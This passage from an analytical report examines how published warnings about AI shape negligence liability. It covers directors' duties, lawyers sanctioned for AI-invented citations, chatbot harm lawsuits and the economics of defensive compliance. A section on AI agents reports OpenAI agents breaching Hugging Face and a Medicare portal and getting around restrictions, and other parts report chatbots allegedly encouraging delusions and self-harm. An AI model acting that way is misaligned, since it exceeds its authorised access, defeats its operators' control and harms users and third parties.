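Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, gave his lecture in Melbourne on 21 May 2026, within a month of the letters from APRA and ASIC, and quoted both. His list of issues "of which directors must be aware" included the cyber threat from AI and named Anthropic's Mythos model. In April, his researchers had looked at the board charters of 21 of Australia's largest listed companies and found that none mentioned the use of generative AI. He thought directors' familiarity with how their company uses AI would "surely" become an increasingly important part of their duty of care.

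A lawyer suing a director could quote all this, but it comes from a lecture, not a judgment. Bell said that a sitting judge should avoid answering questions that might come before him, and he mostly raised such questions without answering them, including whether a director with only a rudimentary knowledge of AI breaches section 180. His main subject was directors' own use of AI, not hackers' use of it. He did not say that a board would be in breach if it ignored ASIC's letter.

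Some law firms have described the lecture in stronger terms. Lander & Rogers' *AI at the board table* calls it a "warning" and "what amounts to a signal for corporate Australia". Halstead and colleagues call the *Bekier* penalties a significant marker for "all directors and officers", although the judge had cleared every non-executive director who went to trial. In *AI governance*, published by the directors' institute AICD, a law firm partner discusses how AI has changed the way courts will assess directors' duties, and the article describes this as the area where boards are "most exposed". Firms that write such alerts have a commercial interest in boards' concern, because worried boards buy more of their advice.

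They may still be right despite that interest. The non-executive directors in *Bekier* narrowly escaped liability, according to the legal journal LSJ, and the judge sharply criticised them for not looking closely enough. But a client alert is better evidence of what lawyers are telling boards than of what a court will decide. An alert can also be used as evidence against directors. If the insurer's solicitors had sent its board an alert in May recommending a review of patching times, ASIC could use it, as it could its own letter, to show that the directors had another reason to ask.

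### The climate precedent

Lawyers have argued before that published warnings change what directors have to foresee. In October 2016 the Australian barristers Noel Hutley and Sebastian Hartford-Davis concluded in a legal opinion that climate change could harm many Australian companies in ways a court would already regard as foreseeable. A director who failed to consider those risks could breach the duty of care in section 180 of the Corporations Act, and they thought someone would probably sue over this eventually. Their argument needed no new statute because it applied the existing duty to a risk that had become more widely known.

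In 2019 the barristers strengthened the argument by pointing out that APRA, ASIC and Australia's central bank had since publicly described climate change as a financial risk. They thought directors' exposure to litigation was rising, probably exponentially. In a third opinion in 2021, they advised that directors could no longer safely assume that considering and disclosing the risk was enough. The firms that told boards in 2026 that regulators' letters had put them "on notice" about AI were making much the same argument.

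No court appears to have relied on the Hutley opinions to find a director liable. In the best-known Australian case of that period, a member of the pension fund REST sued its trustee over climate risk, but the parties settled in November 2020 without a ruling. Parliament has done more than the courts by requiring very large Australian companies to report their climate risks every year since January 2025.

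An English court has come closest to testing the idea. Section 174 of the Companies Act 2006 requires directors to use the care, skill and diligence of a reasonably diligent person who has the knowledge their job calls for, plus any extra knowledge they actually have. A former head of cyber security therefore has to meet a higher standard than a retired accountant on the same board. Carelessness is enough for a breach, as in Australia. But outside financial services no regulator can fine a director simply for breaching section 174, so the company has to sue, or a shareholder has to get a judge's permission to sue on its behalf.

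In *ClientEarth v Shell* (2023), an environmental charity that held 27 Shell shares asked for that permission. It argued that the oil company's directors were mismanaging climate risk, in breach of section 174 and of their duty to promote the company's success. The risk was clearly foreseeable, but Mr Justice Trower refused permission. Shell's directors had to balance climate risk against many other considerations, and he thought a court was poorly equipped to redo that balancing. ClientEarth had to show that the board's approach was outside the range of decisions that reasonable directors could make, and its evidence fell far short of that. The Court of Appeal refused to hear an appeal.

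The case suggests that Hutley and Hartford-Davis were right about foreseeability, but that foreseeability was not the main obstacle. Official warnings can prove that directors had to think about a risk without proving that their conclusion was unreasonable. This is especially true when, as at Shell, the board had a detailed strategy and the dispute was about whether it was the right one.

Claims about AI warnings could be easier to win than claims about climate change. First, climate change harms a company slowly and through many causes, while a theft of customer data happens on a particular day and produces a repair bill. Second, many of the precautions are small. A judge who would not rewrite an oil company's strategy might be willing to say that a board should have asked whether its AI agents could make payments without approval.

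If a British company's board never held the discussion that the ministers asked for in April 2026, the judge would also have no considered decision to respect, and a director would find it hard to explain why the board had skipped such a small step. But the company would still have to prove that a discussion would have led to a precaution, and that the precaution would have stopped the attack. If the directors had spent half an hour on the letter and reasonably decided to change nothing, *ClientEarth* would be a strong precedent in their favour.

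## AI cases in which published warnings have already counted

Most of what lawyers say about directors and AI warnings is still prediction. But since 2023 lawyers have had to answer to judges for trusting AI tools, and since 2025 some of those judges have relied on published warnings. The tools sometimes invent court decisions, with convincing names and quotations, because they generate likely text instead of looking cases up. Some lawyers have filed these inventions, called hallucinations, in court without checking them.

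These rulings concern sanctions and professional discipline, so nobody had to prove that a false citation caused a loss. But the judges still had to decide what a careful lawyer should have known and done, as they would in a negligence claim.

### Lawyers and invented cases

Roberto Mata sued Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight, and the airline answered that he had sued too late. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had limited access to federal cases, so he asked ChatGPT for decisions that would help, and it made some up. A colleague signed the filing that cited them without looking any of them up. Two weeks later, on 15 March 2023, Avianca told the court it could not find most of the cases. The lawyers did not begin to admit what had happened until 25 May.

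Schwartz had heard of ChatGPT from news reports and relatives, and thought it was a kind of search engine. "I just never thought it could be made up," he testified. In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Castel applied existing rules that require lawyers to make reasonable inquiries before they file, and imposed a $5,000 penalty. He called the submission of fake cases an unprecedented circumstance. He found bad faith because the two lawyers had consciously avoided the truth and then misled him, and wrote that the record would look quite different if they had come clean in March. So in 2023, a lawyer who honestly didn't know the risk and quickly admitted the mistake might have been treated leniently.

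The warnings followed within months. In October 2023, England's Bar Standards Board published a blog post that retold the story of *Mata*. The Solicitors Regulation Authority described hallucinations in a report that November, and the judiciary issued guidance to judges in December. In January 2024 the Bar Council, which represents barristers, warned them that even accidentally misleading a court with AI output would be grossly negligent. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, advised that lawyers need not become AI experts but must reasonably understand what a tool can and cannot do, and that the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. The association is a voluntary body whose opinions do not bind anyone, so this was not strictly an official warning.

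An English court relied on the British documents in June 2025, when it decided two cases together. In one, the barrister Sarah Forey had cited non-existent cases for a man who wanted a London council to house him. In the other, Hamad Al-Haroun was claiming £89.4 million from a bank. He had done his own legal research with AI tools, and his solicitor, Abid Hussain, used it without checking it. Of 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist, including one attributed to the judge who received the citations.

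In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, the senior judge, Sharp (2025), wrote that the risks of using AI for legal research were "now well known". She supported this with an appendix of earlier incidents from around the world, then quoted the published guidance at length. She reasoned that because the risks were known, a lawyer who uses AI for research has a professional duty to check the results against an authoritative source. She compared this check to reviewing a trainee's work.

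Contempt of court requires knowing that the material is false or lacking an honest belief that it is true, and the guidance could not prove that the lawyers had known the cases were false. The court accepted that Hussain had been fooled, so he was not in contempt, even though he should have read the warnings. Marriott's directors benefited from a similar distinction between what people should know and what they do know. Forey denied using AI. The court thought she had either invented the citations deliberately or lied when she denied using AI, so there were grounds for contempt proceedings, but it chose not to start them, partly because she was so junior. It referred both lawyers to their regulators.

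Sharp also concluded that publishing guidance "on its own is insufficient". She asked the professional bodies to consider urgently what else they should do, and warned managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers that courts would ask what they had done to make their colleagues comply.

The Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026) records a considerable increase in fake citations in immigration cases in the second half of 2025, despite wide publicity for *Ayinde* and new guidance from the Law Society. The tribunal therefore changed the form lawyers use to apply for judicial review, so that they now have to sign a statement that every case they cite exists, can be found at the reference given and supports their point. Signing makes it hard for a lawyer to claim to have missed the warning.

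The same decision dealt with an immigration adviser, Tahir Mohammed, who cited a case that never existed, probably after clicking on the AI mode of a Google search by mistake. He said he understood the risk only when the tribunal challenged him, and that his regulator, the Immigration Advice Authority, had issued no guidance on AI. The tribunal held that *Ayinde* applied to such advisers anyway, although his document dated from March 2025, three months before that judgment. It would have reported him if he had not already reported himself. This suggests that a professional cannot rely on his own regulator's lack of guidance when regulators of related professions have issued warnings. The case is an imperfect test of that point, because Mohammed was also a practising solicitor and the Solicitors Regulation Authority's warning was meant for him too.

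### Ignorance in 2026

American judges became blunter in 2026. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit found 16 invented quotations and five other serious errors in one brief. Chief Judge Elrod (2026) wrote that if ignorance of the risk of AI hallucinations had ever been an excuse, "it is certainly no longer so". She had just referred to news stories, training courses, scholarly articles, appeals from judges, and a database of 239 American cases in which lawyers had filed documents containing hallucinations.

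That sentence is the clearest judicial statement that publicity can remove an excuse, but the court did not strictly need it to decide the case. The lawyer mainly argued that she had relied on publicly available copies of the cases. The judges did not believe her, and fined her $2,500 partly for her evasive answers.

In *Ledoux v. Outliers*, which a federal court in Tacoma decided in July, a lawyer blamed dozens of inaccurate citations on her unfamiliarity with two popular AI tools, according to NWSidebar's *Federal Court* (2026). The court called her "blind trust" in the tools unfounded, and quoted the Washington State Bar Association's published opinion on AI for the principle that lawyers who use technology must use it competently. It ordered her to pay $3,000 and to certify that she had checked every citation in her later filings. The court was punishing more than ignorance, because she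 had also left some of the false citations in a "corrected" document after her opponents pointed them out.

In England, *Solicitors Regulation Authority Ltd v Abhishek Kumar* (2026) was the first contested case about AI use before the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal. Kumar, a foreign lawyer, had used AI to write his defence to an earlier charge. He admitted this in an email that he had also drafted with AI and that contained more false citations. The tribunal struck him off. It also upheld the earlier charge, which was based on his conviction for employing someone who had no right to work, so the case is weak evidence of how severely the tribunal would punish misuse of AI alone.

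### Why the warnings worked against lawyers

The guidance to lawyers warns of a specific failure, that the tool makes up cases. A lawyer can usually check for this in a few minutes by searching for the case on a free website. Forey said she lacked access to textbooks and paid databases, but Sharp treated this as marginal mitigation at most. The potential loss is large. Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* (2026) reports that a New York judge entered judgment against a company because its lawyer kept filing false citations. Under the Hand formula, avoiding such a loss plainly justifies a few minutes' work. Lawyers also cannot easily argue that reading official documents is someone else's job.

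Few other users of AI are in this position. The accounting firm whose agent paid a false invoice had an equally specific warning after May 2026, but having a person approve payments costs more than looking up a case. A small accounting firm also has less reason than a law firm to know what a cyber agency has published.

Lawyers already had a duty to check their citations before ChatGPT, and Castel enforced it before most of the guidance existed, so the warnings did not create it. Between *Mata* and *Fletcher*, though, judges became less willing to believe that a lawyer could innocently trust the tool. Published warnings and the cases themselves both contributed to that change. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* counts more than 1,600 cases worldwide, and each one that reaches the news makes the next lawyer's claim of ignorance less plausible.

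The standard does seem to have risen for people who work alongside the lawyer using the tool. The Upper Tribunal said supervisors must make sure their staff know the dangers, and a supervisor who lets a junior colleague's fake citations through is likely to be more to blame than a lawyer who misses their own. In April 2026 a federal judge in California ordered a lawyer to pay $1,001 mainly for failing to supervise a colleague, which Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) describes as rare.

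Even a party harmed by a fake citation may now have to catch it. The ABA Journal describes an appeal by a man who had lost after the trial judge relied on non-existent cases. The appeal court agreed that the judge had made a mistake but refused to correct it, because the man's own lawyer had not objected and had put the fake cases into a draft order. A lawyer the magazine interviewed said that lawyers used to check an opponent's citations mainly when something looked odd, but that judges now expect more.

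### Chatbots and children

Warnings have played a smaller part in the lawsuits over chatbots and children, where judges have decided little so far. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. She alleged that they had released a product they knew was dangerous for children, and that Google had earlier declined to release similar technology because of safety concerns.

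In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. She accepted, for the purposes of the motion to dismiss, that the company had created a foreseeable risk by releasing its chatbot to the public, and so owed a duty of care. She did not need an official warning to reach that conclusion. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether Garcia's allegations were true.

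Companies that offer chatbots to children have since received warnings by name. In August 2025, 44 US state and territorial attorneys general wrote to about a dozen AI companies after Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it," they wrote. In December, 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 companies about chatbots that flatter users or encourage their delusions, and asked the companies to commit to a list of safeguards by 16 January 2026.

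These letters are better evidence of notice than almost any of the cyber warnings. They describe the harm, went to the companies that might cause it, and came from officials who can sue. The December letter also suggests precautions. But the letters are poor evidence that the chatbots were dangerous. Under *Rainey*, the Navy crash case, a judge may ask whether the prospect of a lawsuit biased an official report, and an attorney general who threatens to sue has a lawsuit in mind. The letters also came 18 months or more after Setzer's death, too late to help his mother's case.

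Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), their central allegation is that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The complaints allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states. No court has yet tested the allegations.

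The 2025 letters could matter more in this kind of case than in a negligence claim. If a company kept advertising its chatbot as safe after dozens of attorneys general had told it otherwise, the states could argue that it was knowingly misleading people. Many consumer protection laws do not require proof of knowledge, but knowledge can increase the penalty. The company could answer that it had tightened its safeguards after the letters and that its statements were true when it made them.

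### The Surgeon General's advisory

Litigation over social media is further along and also involves a well-known official warning. In May 2023 the US Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, published an advisory on social media and young people's mental health. It said that many signs pointed to a serious risk of harm, and that nobody could yet conclude that social media was safe enough for children. It also described benefits and gaps in the research. Each side can therefore quote it, as each side could quote ASIC's letter on AI and cyber security.

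Thousands of families and school districts have sued the companies behind the main platforms. In 2023, state and federal judges in California allowed many of the claims to go ahead. The judges focused mainly on which platform features federal law protects from lawsuits and whether the companies owed young users a duty of care in designing the rest, and the advisory did not decide the rulings.

At the first trial, in Los Angeles in early 2026, the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. She had started using YouTube at about six and Instagram at about nine. She was in her late teens when the Surgeon General published his advisory, so it was weak evidence of what the companies should have known when she signed up. The jurors saw internal messages and research that predated the advisory and concerned the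 companies' own products. A jury does not give reasons, so nobody can tell how much any single document influenced it.

Families who sue over chatbots will probably face the same problem for several years. If a child was harmed in 2024, the family cannot use a letter from 2025 to prove that the company had notice, but the company's own test results may predate the harm. If a child is harmed in 2027, the attorneys general's letters will predate the harm, and the company will find it much harder to claim that it had no reason to investigate the danger.

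### AI agents in other people's systems

In 2026, one OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems and another, in June, breached a portal holding data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the government was not told until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, 2026).

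None of this is a finding of negligence. Even a breach as alarming as the Medicare incident may not lead to a successful claim, because there may be little damage to compensate if the direct effects really were minor. If an agent did the same thing to a hospital and delayed someone's treatment, the patient would have a much better case, even if OpenAI had been no more careless.

A future claimant against OpenAI would probably rather use these incidents than any official warning to prove that the harm was foreseeable. The company could argue that a cyber agency was speculating about agents in general, but it cannot say that about events involving its own agents. OpenAI's published accounts of the incidents would also avoid the hearsay objection that an agency's report can face in an American court, because they are the company's own statements. Judge Thrash likewise relied on Equifax's earlier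 breaches rather than on the government's alert.

The incidents are weaker evidence against anyone else. American judges usually admit earlier accidents only if they closely resemble the one in dispute, though they are less strict when the claimant is only trying to prove notice. A rival developer could say that its agents work differently and that it tests them more carefully. A court might accept that this made an accident less likely, but it would probably not excuse the developer for failing to consider the possibility.

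An incident also gives notice only to those who know about it, whereas an official warning is public from the day it appears. From June to September, OpenAI may have known about the Medicare breach while other organisations with similar portals did not. If an agent had entered one of those portals in August, it would be unfair to blame the portal's owner for failing to learn from a breach that nobody had announced.

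The 19 listed incidents prove that the harm can happen, but a court can't determine from them how likely another one was. The agents may have carried out millions of tasks without trouble, and a judge applying the Hand formula would need to know how many.

Official warnings are more useful than news of incidents for deciding what a firm should have done, because many warnings recommend precautions. A chain of dental clinics could learn what to change from the Five Eyes agencies' guidance on agents, but not from the news that an agent broke into a government portal. Suppose one of the chain's agents got around its restrictions in December 2026 and a patient sued. The patient's lawyer could use the incidents to answer the chain's argument that only an AI developer's experiments could go wrong in this way, and the guidance to show what precautions a careful clinic could have taken.

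## Whether the pressure makes firms safer or only better documented

The dental chain could respond to that guidance by limiting what its agents' logins let them do, which would protect its patients. It could also pay a consultant to write an AI policy that nobody at the clinics reads. That would be defensive compliance, or spending that lowers a firm's chance of being found liable without lowering the chance of harm. An official warning gives the chain a reason to do either, and the policy may be cheaper.

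### The control and the file

Suppose a company's AI agent has a 5% chance each year of causing an accident that would cost other people $10 million, and the company would have a 60% chance of being held liable for the accident. Its expected liability is therefore 5% of 60% of $10 million, or $300,000 a year. For $200,000 a year, the company could pay trained staff to check the agent's riskier actions, which would halve the chance of an accident. The checks would spare other people $250,000 of expected harm a year, so under the Hand formula the company should adopt them. But they would reduce its own expected liability by only $150,000, so the company would lose money on them.

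For $50,000 a year, its lawyers could instead assemble a file of policies, training certificates and committee minutes. The file would not prevent any accidents, but it would look good in court and cut the chance of being held liable to 30%. That also saves $150,000, so the company buys the file. The company then has even less reason to buy the control, which would save only another $75,000.

The company would choose differently if courts gave credit only for tested controls. Suppose the control also cuts the chance of being held liable to 20%, because the company can show a judge that it works. Expected liability falls to $50,000, a saving of $250,000, so the control is worth buying.

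| What the company buys | Yearly cost | Chance of accident | Chance of being held liable | Expected liability | Cost plus liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | 5% | 60% | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| The file, if courts accept it | $50,000 | 5% | 30% | $150,000 | $200,000 |
| The control, if courts ignore it | $200,000 | 2.5% | 60% | $150,000 | $350,000 |
| The control, if courts credit it | $200,000 | 2.5% | 20% | $50,000 | $250,000 |

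If courts credited the control but still accepted the file, the company would still choose the file, because that would leave it $50,000 better off. Judges must therefore stop rewarding the file as well as reward good precautions. A safe harbour that required only a written programme would have the same effect as a judge who accepted the file.

A frightening warning does not solve this problem. If it led the company to raise its estimate of the chance of an accident from 5% to 8%, the control and the file would each save $240,000, and the file would still be cheaper. The company's own losses matter more. If an accident would also cost the company more than $5 million in repairs and lost business, the control would be worth buying at 5%, even if the company already had the file. Warnings about cyber attacks by criminals are therefore more likely to lead to spending on controls than warnings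 about harm that a company's AI agent might do to strangers, because a cyber attack usually hurts the company too.

Paperwork is more useful than the example suggests. A company can't limit its agents' access without a list of the agents, and a written reminder may get an overdue patch installed. The file in the example is defensive because it doesn't change what anyone at the company does.

### When the standard is vague

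Unlike the company in the example, real companies have to guess their chance of being held liable, because "reasonable care" is vague and so are most of the 2026 warnings. In *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986), Craswell and Calfee analysed how such uncertainty affects people's incentives to obey the law. They had set out the mathematics in a 1985 working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*.

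In their model, a firm chooses how much risk to take, *x*. It gains B(*x*) from taking that risk, and other people suffer expected harm of L(*x*). F(*x*) is the chance that a court will decide the risk was too high, in which case the firm pays for all the harm. The firm's expected gain is

B(*x*) − F(*x*)L(*x*)

while the gain to society as a whole is B(*x*) − L(*x*). Call the level of risk that is best for society *x*\*. If a firm at that level takes slightly more risk, its own gain changes at the rate

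[1 − F(*x*\*)] L′(*x*\*) − F′(*x*\*) L(*x*\*)

where L′ and F′ are the rates at which the harm and the chance of liability rise with risk. The part before the minus sign is the additional harm that the firm expects to get away with. The part after it is what the firm loses by becoming more likely to have to pay for everything. If the result is positive, the firm takes too much risk. If it is negative, the firm is too cautious.

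Calfee and Craswell show that the uncertainty can affect how careful firms are even if courts are equally likely to be too strict and too lenient, because the two parts of the formula need not cancel out. They also consider a rule under which a careless firm pays only for the harm beyond what a careful firm would have caused. Under that rule, uncertainty always makes firms too careless, because a firm that falls slightly short of the standard has almost nothing to pay. A court applies a similar rule when it makes a claimant prove how much of the loss a missing precaution would have prevented.

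In this model, a precise warning gives firms a clear target, while a vague one can lead to too little care or too much. If officials told firms to patch within 14 days and courts took the deadline into account, a firm's chance of losing in court would jump on the fifteenth day, so most firms would try hard to meet the deadline. If officials only say "promptly", the chance rises gradually with each day of delay, and some firms may patch too slowly while others patch faster than is worth the cost. Calfee and Craswell also found that a slightly stricter standard can sometimes make careless firms even more careless, because a firm that is already almost certain to lose has little to gain from modest improvements.

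The incentive to be too cautious can also waste money. Suppose the company in the example could buy a different control for $220,000 that lowered the chance of an accident only from 5% to 4%, but impressed judges enough to cut the chance of being held liable to 10%. The control would save the company $260,000 in liability but spare other people only $100,000 of harm.

In Calfee and Craswell's model, a firm can improve its chances in court only by taking less risk, so the model has no equivalent of the $50,000 file. It therefore explains why vague warnings lead to too little or too much care better than it explains why they lead to paperwork.

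A later article, *Probabilistic Compliance*, argues that clearer law tends to make firms adopt more compliant positions, while the market for legal advice tends to reduce compliance over time. A regulator can counter the market's effect by clarifying the law or by repeating that it is still unclear. If anything, the first law firm alerts of 2026 exaggerated what the warnings required. But by 2028, lawyers who have watched several regulators accept a 30-day patching rule may be telling clients that 30 days is enough.

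### Reasons not to look

Some firms may prefer to keep no records of testing and risks. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer can use such records to show that it took care, but claimants can use them too. The records may help prove that the model caused the harm and that the developer knew it might, which can lead to punitive damages. Developers already have commercial reasons to avoid finding problems with their products, and the threat of lawsuits adds another. Makers of cars, chemicals and consumer goods have the same incentives, but regulators can require them to test or report. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse in AI because developers face so few such rules.

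How a developer releases its model also affects what a victim can prove. If customers use the model through the developer's servers, the developer can keep logs. But if it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), anyone can run a copy privately, and the victims of an attack may never find out which model the attacker used. Liability can therefore encourage the riskier kind of release. Negligence law reduces this incentive, because a jury may decide that publishing the weights was itself careless. Strict liability has no such check, so Ramakrishnan does not think it solves the problem.

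Negligence law also gives a company's lawyers an argument for safety. They can tell the chief executive that following or exceeding best practice offers some protection from a ruinous judgment. They couldn't make that argument under strict liability, because the company would have to pay however careful it had been. The argument is strongest when an official document sets out best practice, as the Five Eyes agencies' guidance on AI agents does.

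However, a firm will spend only so much to protect itself from ruin. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. A basic safety programme costing $10 million cuts the risk from 2% to 1%, an advanced one costing $50 million cuts it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costing $200 million cuts it to 0.1%. Ramakrishnan says negligence law gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the two better programmes. But the developer cannot lose more than its $5 billion, so once it has the basic programme, its expected loss is at most 1% of that, or $50 million. It might pay another $40 million for the advanced programme if this were sure to satisfy a jury. It would not pay another $190 million for the comprehensive one, although upgrading from the advanced programme would spare other people $800 million of expected harm for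 $150 million.

A developer that has already caused a disaster may even take bigger risks, hoping to earn enough to survive the lawsuit. For these reasons Ramakrishnan concludes that governments must require developers to investigate their risks in advance, with independent experts checking that they do. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) are also sceptical of relying on lawsuits.

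### Doctors and the standard of care

No study has yet followed a group of firms through a series of AI lawsuits. But economists have studied how American doctors respond to malpractice law, using changes that made some easier to sue than others.

Courts in many states used to compare a doctor with others in the same area, but some states later switched to a national standard. In *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior*, Frakes (2013) found that after the switch, the gap between a state's rate of use of various treatments and tests and the national rate shrank by 30% to 50%. If a state's doctors had performed an operation 20% more often than the national average, for example, the gap would have fallen to between 10% and 14%. This is good evidence that professionals change what they do, as well as what they write down, when the law changes what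 it expects of them. But Frakes found no associated change in patients' health.

A working paper from the following year, *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2014), is more encouraging. It measured the quality of care more directly, using cancer screening rates, avoidable hospital stays, injuries to mothers during childbirth and hospital deaths from certain conditions. It compared limits on damages, which make losing a lawsuit less expensive, with changes to the legal standard of care. Limits on damages had almost no effect on quality. Even at the favourable end of the statistical range, doctors without that protection had hospital death rates only 2% lower. Quality rose substantially when states changed the standard to demand better care, and it did not fall when they changed the standard to tolerate worse care.

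These results may be compatible with the earlier ones. Moving towards the national average means more treatment in some states and less in others, so an overall comparison can hide improvements in the states where the standard went up.

Frakes and Jena complain that researchers had talked about liability "pressure" without asking "pressure to do what?" Malpractice law mostly holds doctors to the customs of their own profession, so doctors set the standard that courts apply to them. More pressure under this rule only makes them guess more nervously about what a court will consider customary. A warning to take AI seriously is similar, because a firm that doesn't know what to change can only do more of what its competitors do. The guidance that a person should approve an agent's high-impact actions is more like a change in the standard, but it is only advice, whereas doctors in these studies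 risked losing in court if they didn't follow the standards.

Doctors also provide some care mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, studied the American military's health system. Soldiers on active duty cannot sue over negligent treatment at a military hospital. Their families can, and so can soldiers treated at civilian hospitals. When the military closed hospitals on some bases, patients had to go elsewhere for reasons unrelated to their health, which allowed a fair comparison. Immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital patients by about 5%, with no measurable harm to them.

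In an interview published as *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, the researchers said much of the difference seemed to come from fewer diagnostic tests. They also said the effect on American health spending was limited, and in the paper they describe the evidence as only suggestive. If they are right, fear of lawsuits wastes some money in hospitals, but most of what doctors do there has other causes.

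Companies that use AI might waste more than doctors do. An unnecessary blood test at least gives the doctor some information about the patient, whereas an AI policy can have no connection to what the software does. Patients may also notice that a doctor is careless, but customers usually can't see how a company has set up its AI agents.

### Patching flaws on an official list

In 2021 CISA, the American cyber agency, launched its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. CISA adds a software flaw only if attackers are already using it and a patch or other remedy exists. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) explains that most federal civilian agencies then have to fix the flaw by a set date, typically within two to three weeks. For private firms the catalogue is only advice.

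If such alerts worked well, firms would fix the listed flaws quickly. The newest figures come from Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches. According to the trade site CISO Platform, organisations completely fixed only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* adds that attackers got in through software flaws in 31% of breaches, more than by any other route.

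Firms were apparently fixing far more flaws than before and still falling behind. Verizon's report compares this to a treadmill that is speeding up, according to Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*. The median organisation had 16 listed flaws to patch, compared with 11 a year earlier. Mitchell (2026), in *Qualys data shows vulnerability backlog widening sharply*, reports that the number of individual cases, such as one flaw on one computer, rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million over four years. The median time between finding a case and closing it stayed at nine days. The 43-day figure is longer because it runs until a flaw has been fixed on the last affected computer in the organisation.

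Abbasi works for Qualys, which supplied Verizon with more than a billion patching records. Tenable also supplied data. Both companies sell products for managing software flaws, so they benefit if customers think the problem is getting worse. The records probably come from organisations that take patching seriously enough to pay for such products, so other firms may patch more slowly.

Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* reports that attackers began using the flaws it studied an average of seven days before a patch existed. Of 52 well-known flaws that it tracked in detail, attackers had exploited half before anyone announced them. A firm that followed every official alert on the day it appeared would still have been exposed to those attacks, though it would have been exposed for fewer weeks afterwards.

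None of these figures shows what firms would have done without the list. One way to find out is to compare how quickly organisations fix listed and unlisted flaws. In 2024 the security ratings company Bitsight reported a median of 174 days for listed flaws and 621 days for unlisted ones. Some of that difference must come from the attacks, since firms hurry to fix flaws that criminals are using whether or not an agency has listed them. Bitsight also found that federal agencies, which have to meet the deadlines, were more likely to do so than other organisations.

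Binding rules may also explain differences between industries. *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (2026), a study of critical flaws, found that health care and telecommunications fixed them faster than other sectors, and it gives regulation as the presumed reason. It also found that quicker public disclosure of flaws did not necessarily lead to quicker repairs. Its median repair time was 1,668 days, more than four years, so its figures are not directly comparable with Verizon's.

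Software makers seem to respond to official attention. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025) describes an early study in which makers released patches faster when an official emergency response team disclosed the flaw than when someone else did. But the paper says there is little data on whether CISA's orders, or the Federal Trade Commission's threat of legal action over Log4j, changed how quickly firms install patches.

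### Lawyers who don't want a report

After a cyberattack, a company usually hires investigators to find out how it happened. A written report would help the company prevent another attack but would also help anyone who sued it. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed 69 lawyers, investigators, insurers and others between 2020 and 2022 about how companies deal with this conflict for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023).

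None of the 23 lawyers asked about final reports always encouraged investigators to write one, and about half said they normally told investigators not to. Lawyers had become more nervous after courts ordered companies such as Capital One to hand over reports the companies had expected to keep confidential. One lawyer had commissioned written reports about 75% of the time before the Capital One ruling, and afterwards went without them at least 75% of the time. An investigator estimated that lawyers now asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to list everything the company had got wrong.

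Lawyers were particularly afraid of written recommendations. If investigators recommend nine improvements and the company makes three, a claimant can use the other six against it after the next attack. Many lawyers therefore preferred to pass on advice orally, and thought this was enough. Most of the investigators disagreed, saying that technical advice is hard to remember, that the people who heard it leave, and that an IT manager who wants money for better security needs a document to show senior managers. Some lawyers were also more willing to have a report written when the company had strong defences, so the companies that most needed to learn from an attack were the least likely to have a record of it.

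Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews cannot show exactly how common these practices are or what causes them. But they spoke to lawyers at 70% of the firms that worked with more than two large cyber insurers, and those firms handle a large share of attacks. The lawyers also had little reason to exaggerate a practice that makes them look bad.

The interviews were more mixed on the work companies do before an attack, such as risk assessments. Some lawyers removed red labels and dramatic language from these documents. But most of the people interviewed doubted that fear of lawsuits stopped companies from doing such work, because preventing an attack is worth much more than avoiding an embarrassing document. This is good news for the 2026 warnings, which mostly recommend precautions in advance. However, a warning also gives a company's lawyers even more reason to keep recommendations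 out of writing. If an investigator recommends in writing that the company restrict its AI agents, and the Five Eyes agencies have already said the same thing, a claimant can easily argue that the company had no excuse for ignoring the advice.

### Policies that satisfy judges

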